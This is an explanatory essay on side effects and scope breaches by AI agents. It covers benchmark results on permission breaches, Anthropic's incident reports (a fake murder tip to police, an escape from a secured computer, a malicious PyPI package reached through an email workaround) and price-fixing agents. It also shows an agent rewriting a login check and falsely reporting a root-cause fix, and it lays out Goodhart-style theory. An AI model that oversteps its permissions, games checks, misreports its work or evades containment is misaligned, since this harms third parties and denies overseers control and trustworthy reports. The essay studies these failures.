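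Agents can also overstep their permissions through carelessness. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange medical care for patients and sometimes need their consent first. In 76% of runs, the agents opened the document that explains when to get consent. They still overstepped their permissions in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs in which they hadn't opened it. For example, they booked care without asking the patient, or sent out appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them.

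The agents weren't taking shortcuts like the robot's, which should have made their runs shorter. Among runs that achieved every required outcome, those with a breach took 80 steps and the valid ones took 56. When the same model did the same job both ways, the run with the breach was shorter in only a third of the pairs. Length may be partly a cause of the breaches, since a longer run offers more chances to slip. In seven of the hardest cases, almost all the agents missed the same permission, which looks like oversight.

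BLIND-ACT identifies deference to the user as another cause. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the enormous disk partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then wrote that it should go ahead because the user had requested it. In another run, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure and named a safer setting, but applied the insecure one.

People often look for an agent's motive in what it writes afterwards. The Replit agent wrote that it had panicked. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Yue's agent replied that it remembered her instruction and had violated it.

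None of this is evidence of why the agents acted. A language model generates an apology in the same way as any other text, by continuing the conversation, which by then includes an angry user and an account of the damage. "I panicked" is what a person might write at that point. The model has no separate record of what caused its earlier actions. For example, if Yue's instruction had dropped out of the conversation, the agent can't have had access to it while deleting her emails. It could have taken the instruction from her later complaint.

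An agent's account of its work can mislead even when written straight afterwards. Qu and colleagues asked an agent to make a failing test of an administrators' page pass. The agent rewrote the login check to let everyone in, then reported that it had found and fixed the root cause. Logs of what the agent read and did are better evidence, as are repeated runs with the instruction restored or the obstacle removed. The PocketOS agent may well have guessed, but the evidence for that would be a log showing no check before the deletion.

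### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Incidents like these usually become public because the victim writes about them, but the developer Anthropic reported on its own models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes Claude models that ran commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

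*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an anonymous tip about a murder case, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, and turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

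The tasks that the report describes in detail were web search, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, none of which had anything to do with hacking. This list comes from a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most cases, the model couldn't finish the task as set and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. ScopeBench forces agents to make the same choice, but here it arose by accident in ordinary work.

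Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. It adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so clear instructions can't be the only defence.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, where it found recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. The impact was minimal partly by luck, since a false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. There is no count of the runs that went well, so the cases can't show how common such behaviour is.

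### Agents told to maximise profit

A business goal can leave out the customers and competitors who bear the consequences. Suppose two shops sell the same drink, which costs them $1. If both charge $2, they split 100 customers a day and each makes $50. If both charge $3, they split 90 customers and each makes $90. A shop that drops to $2 while the other stays at $3 gets all 100 customers and makes $100 that day. But the other shop will then cut its price too, and each will go back to making $50 a day.

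If two shops both keep their price at $3, each makes $900 over ten days. A shop that undercuts the other on the first day makes $100 that day and $50 on each of the next nine, for a total of $550. An agent that maximises long-run profit therefore has a reason to keep prices high, even if it never communicates with its competitor. Its reward function does not include the extra dollar that each customer pays as a loss.

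In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market, with instructions to pursue long-run profit and no mention of collusion. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above that level the prices were, and the agents often wrote about avoiding a price war in their plans.

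Agents that can write to each other have gone further. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, described how Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending machine for a year with orders to do whatever it took to maximise its final bank balance. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded the other agents to fix their prices. It also promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it.

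Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a harsher case from Andon Labs' tests. An early version of the model turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off supply to dictate the competitor's prices.

By Ward and colleagues' test, the higher prices customers paid were a side effect, because the same profit from lower prices would have met the agents' goal equally well. The threat was a means, because the agent intended to use it to control its competitor.

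It is less clear that the agents did more than they were asked. "Whatever it takes" could be read as permission, just as the word "powerful" may have encouraged models to tamper with a chess game. Andon Labs also saw signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised the simulation, and an agent may treat imaginary customers differently from real ones. The simulated market had no competition authority, so the agent lost nothing by fixing prices. A real owner could be prosecuted for price fixing, but a goal defined as the bank balance after one year would not count a fine imposed after that year.

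## Why optimising an incomplete goal damages what it omits

The agents that fixed prices took money from customers because their goal included only their own balance. The robot broke a vase because its goal included only the door and the steps. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He observed that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its goal depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

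Suppose an agent heats a house and loses a point for every minute until the rooms reach 20 degrees. Its goal doesn't include fuel or noise. Turning the boiler up always saves a little time, so the agent turns it up as far as it will go, which also maximises fuel use and noise. If the agent also lost points for using fuel, it would stop turning the boiler up once the extra fuel lost it more points than the extra speed saved.

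The word "often" matters in Russell's sentence because the pattern has exceptions. The heating agent, for example, has no reason to change the colour of the walls, because repainting them doesn't warm the house. Russell was writing a short comment for Edge.org and didn't work out when the pattern holds, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did so for a simple model of the world in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

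### Three uses for a limited supply of land

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can change the world only through a robot. The world has L attributes, and people are better off with more of any of them. Every attribute uses limited resources, so once the robot has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot's stated goal, called a proxy, includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. Raising any included attribute always raises the score, and the robot acts until it has maximised that score.

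Suppose a town has 12 units of land for farms, housing and parks. The land's true value to residents is the sum of the square roots of the three areas, so each extra unit of parkland adds less than the one before. The agent's stated goal counts only farms and housing. At the start, each use has 3 units and the other 3 are empty.

| Farms, housing, parks | Score on the stated goal | True value |
|---|---|---|
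| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The agent first builds on the empty land, and everyone gains. Then only the parks are left. Taking the first unit of parkland adds 0.23 to the value of farms and housing and removes 0.32 from the value of the parks. Taking the last unit adds 0.21 and removes 1. Residents become worse off than at the start only when the parks shrink to about a tenth of a unit. The score on the stated goal rises at every step, so someone who watched only that score would miss the harm.

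The best division is 4 units for each use, which is worth 6. The agent comes close to this value on the way but has no reason to stop there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best division gives each quantity 5, for a total of 20. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the goal, these end up at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the researchers' calculation, true value rose at first, then fell quickly, and eventually dropped below its starting level whichever two quantities the goal included.

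### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes to the world settle down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If some parkland were left, the robot could raise its score by turning a little of it into housing, so its changes would not yet have settled down.

They point out that this outcome isn't necessarily bad. If the town had started with 1 unit for each use, its land would have been worth 3, and an agent that left it with no parks would still have raised that to 4.90. With square roots, whether the agent leaves people worse off depends on where they started.

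Their main theorem gives two conditions for a much worse result, in which the agent eventually pushes true value below any chosen level. First, going too far in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

The theorem holds because the possible states of the world that give people at least a given level of value have a highest score on the stated goal, and the agent can exceed that score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute. The new state must fall below the given level of value, because it scores higher than every state that meets it. An agent that keeps raising its score must therefore end up below that level, whatever method it uses to optimise.

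The square-root town fails the second condition because parks can't shrink below zero, and losing all of them removes only a limited amount of value. Now suppose the third use of the land is reservoirs, the town has no other water, and value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three areas. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number.

| Farms, housing, reservoirs | True value with logarithms |
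|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.30 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 4.11 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 1.26 |
| almost 6, almost 6, 0.001 | −3.32 |

As the reservoirs shrink towards nothing, true value falls without limit, so the final result is worse than any starting point. Residents also become worse off earlier than they do with the parks, once the reservoirs fall below about 0.87 units rather than 0.1.

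Which formula is more realistic depends on what the goal leaves out. More housing can make up for a lost park, but not for a lack of water. The theorem is most worrying when the goal leaves out something that people can't replace.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the general name for this kind of failure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people rely on it to control something. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

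| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | the measure contains noise, so the highest scores are partly luck | a team chooses basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | the measure works in ordinary conditions but fails at extreme values | a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for |
| Causal | acting on the measure changes its connection with the goal | someone builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind |
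| Adversarial | somebody with different goals exploits the measure | people breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the cobra story may be a legend. Learned reward functions can have the causal problem too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which a system may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. An agent that optimises this reward then writes longer answers that are no better.

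The land example is closest to the extremal form. A higher score on the stated goal means a higher true value while there is empty land, but a lower one once the agent starts using the parks. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a version of this in which a simplified measure is accurate enough under the conditions people have seen, but optimisation moves the world out of those conditions. Chance plays no part in the land example, because the agent can measure farms and housing perfectly.

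This matters because noise alone usually does less harm. A team that chooses the tallest players will be disappointed in some of them, but its players will probably still be better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), studied a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, optimising the measure very hard is merely of little use. But if enormous errors are common enough compared with enormous successes, the options with the highest scores are mostly those with the largest errors, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result.

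Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't work out in advance where optimisation will turn harmful, and that general-purpose AI systems therefore need a limit on how hard anyone optimises them. We can find the turning point in the land example only because we wrote down the true value, and a designer who could do that would give it to the agent. But people may still be able to detect the turning point when it comes. The town's residents, for example, would notice their parks disappearing if any of them looked.

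### How much information a safe goal needs

If leaving one thing out can be so harmful, a designer might try to describe everything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) gives a minimum for how much information that would take.

In their model, an agent's policy leads to an outcome, which is the whole course of events that follows. The *true reward* r\* scores each outcome from −1 to 1 by the designer's standards. The *proxy reward* r̂ is the stated goal. The agent learns how its environment works and then follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

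Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing this agent with two others. The first acts without information about its environment or what people want, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies on the floor. The best average true reward such an agent can get is V₀. The second is highly capable but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Its average true reward is V̄. The researchers focus on situations where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is much higher. They set a safety threshold V† between the two and call an agent's performance catastrophic if its average true reward falls below V†.

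By this definition, an outcome is a catastrophe if people would have been better off with a useless agent, even if nobody dies. The definition assumes that ignorant behaviour is fairly safe, which is true of a robot lying on the floor but not of an untrained agent steering a car on a motorway.

One example is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its stated goal is to have few power cuts and code that passes simulation tests. Most cuts happen because a safety system shuts equipment down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent could hardly get a software change accepted, but this one is capable enough to put the whole grid at risk of a blackout.

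A safe goal needs so much information because the designer writes it before knowing which outcomes will be possible. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of environment, each with its own list of outcomes that an agent can bring about. On every list, 1 outcome in 100 is safe and worth 1 point, and the rest are worth 0. The agent picks the outcome on its list that scores highest on the stated goal, so the designer has to write a goal that ranks a safe outcome first on many different lists.

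A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If safe outcomes have to come top at least half the time, the goal needs at least 2.3 bits of information for each list, or about 2,300 bits for all 1,000. The general result is

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) × d_KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I(r\*; r̂) | how many bits of information the stated goal carries about the true reward |
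| p_att | the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over environments, for the outcome with the highest such chance |
| V† | the safety threshold |
| V̄ and σ̄ | the average and the standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent pursues an unrelated goal |
| Bern(p) | a biased coin that lands heads with probability p |
| d_KL(A ‖ B) | a measure, here in bits, of how much coin A differs from coin B, which is 0 if they are the same |

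In the example, p_att is 1/1,000 because each outcome is on only one of the 1,000 lists. The two coins land heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, which gives the 2.3 bits. The example leaves out the term σ̄/2, which lowers the general minimum somewhat. If a stated goal carries less information than the formula requires, a fully capable agent that optimises it will perform catastrophically on average.

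Marklund and colleagues estimate the size of this minimum for a coding agent. Describing one outcome in full, with every request, log and piece of data, might take terabytes. Any one outcome is very unlikely to be possible, so the goal might have to cover millions or billions of them, and nobody could supply that much information.

The theorem doesn't establish these figures, and the total depends heavily on them. Making safe outcomes much rarer raises the minimum only slowly. If 1 outcome in 100,000 were safe instead of 1 in 100, each list would need 7.3 bits instead of 2.3. A billion such lists would need less than a gigabyte, which a large AI company could easily store. Each list would need terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. That may be true if an outcome is any possible string of data, because most such strings are gibberish, but a designer could exclude the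 gibberish with one short rule.

### Whether values generalise

The theorem doesn't account for such rules because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives the agent no information about any other. A designer who objected to a broken vase in the kitchen would have to object separately to one in the hall. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a fuller treatment to future work.

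They do examine one case, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group are equally good. The formula stays the same, except that p_att is now the chance that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in the group. The researchers argue that this may not help much, because if the outcomes in a group are so similar that they are all possible in exactly the same environments, the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

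The result depends mostly on that assumption. The group of outcomes in which the robot is at the door and nothing is broken includes many that differ only in details such as where the robot's feet landed or how the dust settled, and in almost any room the robot can bring about at least one of them. If an agent can reach a group like this in half of all environments, 1/p_att is 2, and the minimum in the earlier example falls from 2,300 bits to about 5. The case that a safe goal needs an impossible amount of information therefore depends on how narrow the groups are, and people's values seem to generalise quite broadly. A safe goal may still be hard to write, because the formula gives only a minimum.

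### Why a limited agent can still be useful

An agent with a poor goal can still do some good if it doesn't optimise too hard, as the first stage of the land example suggests. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this and call it Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent chooses among policies at random, with probabilities P that maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − d_KL(P ‖ P₀).

Here P₀ is a random choice among the best policies available to an agent that has no information, d_KL measures how far P departs from P₀, and λ is the strength of optimisation. An agent with λ close to zero almost ignores its goal and behaves as P₀ does, while one with a very large λ does almost anything to raise its score.

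Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information K greater than zero, there is a goal carrying at most K bits, and a strength λ, with which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that some policies in P₀ may turn out better than others, so that a hint about which to prefer is useful. The result doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, and it applies to a well-chosen goal, not to every poor one. Limiting the agent also limits how much good it can do.

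### When omitted things don't compete with the goal

Many things that people value don't compete with an agent's task. If the town's laws forbid building on parks, the agent in the land example stops at 4.5, 4.5 and 3, which is its best result for the residents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the robot can't affect the omitted attributes, and the goal assigns the correct value to the others, a higher score always means a higher true value. They add that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things, and that attempts to do so have drawbacks.

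The model assumes that every pair of attributes competes, which is too strong an assumption for most everyday tasks. For example, breaking a vase wouldn't help a translation program produce better translations. But whether two things compete depends partly on what the agent can do. An agent that can only rearrange existing buildings doesn't threaten a park, but it would put the park at risk if it could apply for planning permission.

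Pursuing a goal can also benefit things the goal omits, if they help to achieve it. A delivery company that counts only parcels delivered on time still has to keep its vans in good repair. AlphaZero's goal gives no value to a queen, but it usually keeps its queen because that helps it win. This protection is limited to what is useful for the goal, so the delivery company has a reason to repair a van's brakes but not to make the driver's seat comfortable.

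The theorem also assumes a goal for which more is always better. An agent that only has to make 15 widgets seems to have no reason to take over a town's land. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the agent loses points equal to the square of the difference between 15 and the number of widgets it makes. Its expected loss is then

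(average output − 15)² + variance of output.

An agent may hit its target of 15 widgets on average, but its output still varies because machines break down and deliveries arrive late. If the variance is 4, it loses 4 points on average. Buying spare machines and taking control of its suppliers might cut the variance to 1, and the average loss to 1 point. Reducing the variance to almost nothing might require control over anyone who could interfere.

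However, the gains shrink quickly. Once the variance has fallen to 1, no further precaution can gain the agent more than 1 point, so even a modest penalty for disruption would outweigh that gain. A pure maximiser without such a penalty would continue anyway, but language-model agents often put in less effort than they could.

### Goals that give everything some weight

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies even if a goal leaves out only one attribute in a hundred, but it covers only attributes with no weight at all. A rough weight is much better than none, so the theorem doesn't show that only a perfect goal is safe. Suppose the town's agent counts parks at only a fraction w of their true importance, so its stated goal is √farms + √housing + w√parks.

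| Weight on parks (w) | Final farms, housing, parks | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 |
| 0.2 | 5.88, 5.88, 0.24 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 5.33, 5.33, 1.33 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 6.00 |

With a fifth of the proper weight, the agent leaves people better off than the 5.20 they started with. A weight of 0.2 also helps in the reservoir case, raising the value from 3.30 to 3.48, but a weight of 0.1 leaves people worse off. Small weights work here because the agent can adjust the amount of land in small steps. The robot had only two routes, so a small penalty for breaking the vase did not change its choice.

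The best reason to expect language-model agents to do less damage than the theorem suggests is that a goal learned from people is likely to give most important things at least some weight. Marklund and colleagues still intend their results to cover goals learned from human feedback as well as handwritten ones, and the desktop tests described earlier showed that an agent doesn't always act on what it has learned.

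### Correcting the goal along the way

Both theorems about harm assume that the goal never changes. In practice, people revise goals when they see the results. Suppose the town's agent has reached 4.5 units of farmland, 4.5 of housing and 3 of parkland, and the residents notice that another unit of parkland would be worth more than another unit of farmland. They tell the agent to count farms and parks and to leave housing alone. It divides the 7.5 units of farmland and parkland equally between the two, which brings the total value to 5.99. If the residents then tell it to count farms and housing and to leave parks alone, the value comes within 0.002 of the maximum.

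Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure eventually reaches the best possible state if people always choose the attributes where an extra unit of resources is worth most and least to them, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. If the robot can affect the omitted attributes, people can still guarantee some improvement, but only if it doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to how fast they can react. A robot that destroyed an entire park to gain a square metre of housing would do harm before anyone could respond, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Wiener's 1960 warning likewise concerned machines too fast to stop. The robot also mustn't prevent people from changing its goal, as the coffee robot that guards its off switch would.

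Marklund and colleagues likewise say their theory covers a goal that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They expect an agent to do better if it can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and receive feedback as it works, but they leave open when this would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

Their results also apply only to goals that score outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. The theory doesn't cover training an agent to copy human actions. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover most AI systems now in use either, because developers usually stop training early and then release the system with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen system isn't explicitly optimising any outcome while people use it. It may still behave as if it were, and they leave the question of when it is safe to future research.

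## How side effects change as agents become more capable

The theorems on incomplete goals describe agents that optimise without limit. Real agents fall well short of this, but each generation gets closer, so many people expect side effects to get worse. That expectation combines three claims: more capable agents find more harmful plans, their plans are harder for people to check, and people give them more to do with less supervision.

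The robot with the vase shows why the first claim doesn't always hold. It took a 7-step route that scored 13 because the 9-step detour scored only 11. If an upgrade lets it climb, it may find a 5-step route over a glass table, which scores 15 but smashes the table, or a 6-step route over the sofa, which scores 14 and breaks nothing. Climbing gives the robot more plans to choose from, and if its goal ignores furniture, it will choose the shortest. Owners also matter, because someone whose robot almost never breaks anything may send it into fifty rooms and stop watching.

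### Early experiments with stronger optimisation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic tests. They trained agents in simulation to manage traffic, respond to an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play an Atari game. Each agent learned from a flawed reward function, and the researchers separately scored how well it did what they wanted. They made some agents more capable than others, for example by giving them larger neural networks, longer training or finer control over their actions.

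In one traffic simulation, agents controlled self-driving cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys, but the reward function measured average speed. Agents with small networks let the cars merge, while those with larger networks stopped a car on the ramp, which kept traffic on the motorway moving quickly.

A hypothetical example shows how stopping one car can earn an agent a higher reward when the reward is average speed. If one car merges and all ten cars slow to 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If that car stops and the other nine continue at 25, the average is 22.5. The stopped car lowers the average only a little, even though it never finishes its journey.

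Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed reward functions. With five of them, true performance fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases it dropped suddenly at some level of ability, so a designer who had tested only weaker agents would have seen no warning.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the same problem in language models. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgements, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved.

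The simplest way to optimise is to have the model write n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The gain in true quality followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. For this method, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results:

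| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

When a small reward model chose the best of 60,000 answers, its choice was about as good as when it chose from four, even though the reward score kept rising with the number of answers. True quality peaked higher with larger reward models.

Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but when both were optimised equally hard, overoptimisation harmed it no more than the smaller one. The harm in this experiment therefore came from optimising harder against a flawed score, rather than from the model being more capable. Pan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of capability and optimisation as clearly, because a larger network in their simulations was also better at finding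 high-scoring plans.

Later work has extended these results and softened them. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and optimised against a cautious combination of their scores. When they chose the best of n answers this way, the fall almost disappeared. In the tests of cheating described earlier, training for reasoning made models exploit flaws more often. But some of the newest models almost never cheated, so a model's ability alone doesn't determine how it behaves.

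Most of these failures are reward hacking, since the agents missed the intended goal itself. They are relevant to side effects because the cause is similar. In both cases, an agent gets better at raising a score that leaves something out.

### Mythos Preview: rarer failures with worse consequences

By 2026, developers were reporting on agents that did real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model in April, describes the model as the company's best-aligned so far and probably also its riskiest in terms of misaligned behaviour.

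Anthropic uses the example of two mountain guides to explain how side effects change as agents become more capable. A novice guide may be careless, and an experienced guide takes more care. But clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and follow that guide to the most remote and dangerous places, so they may still be in greater danger.

Anthropic tested how careful its models were by putting them halfway through tasks that were hard to finish without side effects, telling them time was short and giving them nobody to ask. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of these tests. In another 0.5% it was ineffective, for example because it gave up without looking properly for a safe solution. Both rates were lower than those of every earlier model Anthropic tested. Anthropic also restarted real coding sessions from just before the point where a model had done something destructive.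 Mythos Preview was again less destructive than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, although the size of the difference depended heavily on which sessions Anthropic used.

The evidence about damage comes from incidents inside the company. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also published an internal user's code on a public website. In a test, a simulated user told it to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had asked for.

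Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. Nearly all of them, including all the severe ones, involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response. It attributed the rise in incidents mainly to wider use, and to a lesser extent to slightly worse behaviour in those earlier versions.

A list of incidents can't show how much damage an average failure does, and Anthropic didn't report an average. The 0.3% figure is also limited because it comes from a simulation in which a second model played the part of the computer. Anthropic admitted that its regular audits hadn't clearly shown how severe the problem could be, because they didn't reproduce long sessions on networked computers well.

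### How total harm can grow while the failure rate falls

Total harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate and by the damage per failure. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure rate | 8% | 0.8% |
| Failures | 80 | 400 |
| Hours of work lost per failure | 1 | 5 |
| Total hours lost | 80 | 2,000 |
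| Average hours lost per task | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The newer agent's failure rate is a tenth of the older one's, but it loses 25 times as much work in total. If people had given it only the original 1,000 tasks, it would have lost 40 hours of work, half as much as the older agent, so the whole increase in this example comes from people using it more. At the new level of use, the failure rate would have to fall to 0.032% to bring the total back to 80 hours.

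People might still be right to use it that much. If each task saves 2 hours, the older agent saves 2,000 hours and loses 80, while the newer one saves 100,000 and loses 2,000. Users who bear the losses themselves are better off than before. But people who don't use the agent, such as customers whose records disappear, face more failures and get none of the savings.

The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread. The newer agent's 2,000 hours could come from 400 failures of 5 hours each, or from 399 failures of 1 hour and a single failure of 1,601 hours. A company could absorb regular 5-hour losses as routine, but in the second case the agent might look safe until the 1,601-hour failure.

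People probably do hand over more as agents improve. Anthropic said it used Mythos Preview quite broadly inside the company, often with more access and less human involvement than it gave earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Attempting those migrations also introduced a risk of data loss that was absent when nobody attempted them.

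### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

If capability made agents steadily more reckless, each new model should behave worse than the last. Anthropic's later reports show a less regular pattern.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 described an "apparent regression" in destructive behavior. Anthropic again restarted coding sessions from just before a model had acted destructively, this time letting each tested model take up to eight further actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview, and both did so more often than Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

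In this experiment, another model also rated how far the effects of each run reached, counting only the destructive runs. Mythos 5 had the widest effects. For example, it was more likely to change a database that other people used, where other models changed only local code. It differed more from Opus 4.8 than from Mythos Preview. Three models from one company are a small sample, but this result supports the mountain-guide comparison better than the April incidents do. Destructive behaviour was rare overall, and Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions.

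The next model, Mythos 5.1, broke the pattern. It outperformed Mythos 5 on most tests of ability, but Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that it tried to reach resources outside its test environment significantly less often. It also ignored explicit constraints less than earlier models did. In monitored use inside the company, it sometimes worked around safety checks, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, always in service of the user's task. The problem came partly from training tasks that had accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and other credentials, a habit that spread to other tasks.

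These percentages can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. The 0.3% for Mythos Preview comes from simulated tests designed to tempt the model, the 1–2% for Mythos 5 from coding sessions, and the 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 from individual completions.

Anthropic meanwhile rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" with Mythos 5.1, up from "very low", because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Later that month, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November report on Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

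### The cybersecurity incidents

The incidents behind the new rating happened during exercises in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of them. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

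Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional one in the exercise. It assumed the company was part of the task, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Mythos 5 went further and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to register the email address. It first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

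A less capable agent would probably have given up at the phone number. This is the clearest case of ability leading to a more harmful plan, because each further step required skill and the goal gave the model no reason to stop.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to what it calls biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When copies of the model saw the same computer output without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because of what the models had written. It later concluded that it shouldn't have relied on the models' statements about what they believed.

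In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do harm on the real internet. Alternatively, it may show that they still persuade themselves that harmful actions are acceptable. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies outside the test. Still, Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so the drop is evidence that training can reduce this behaviour without reducing ability.

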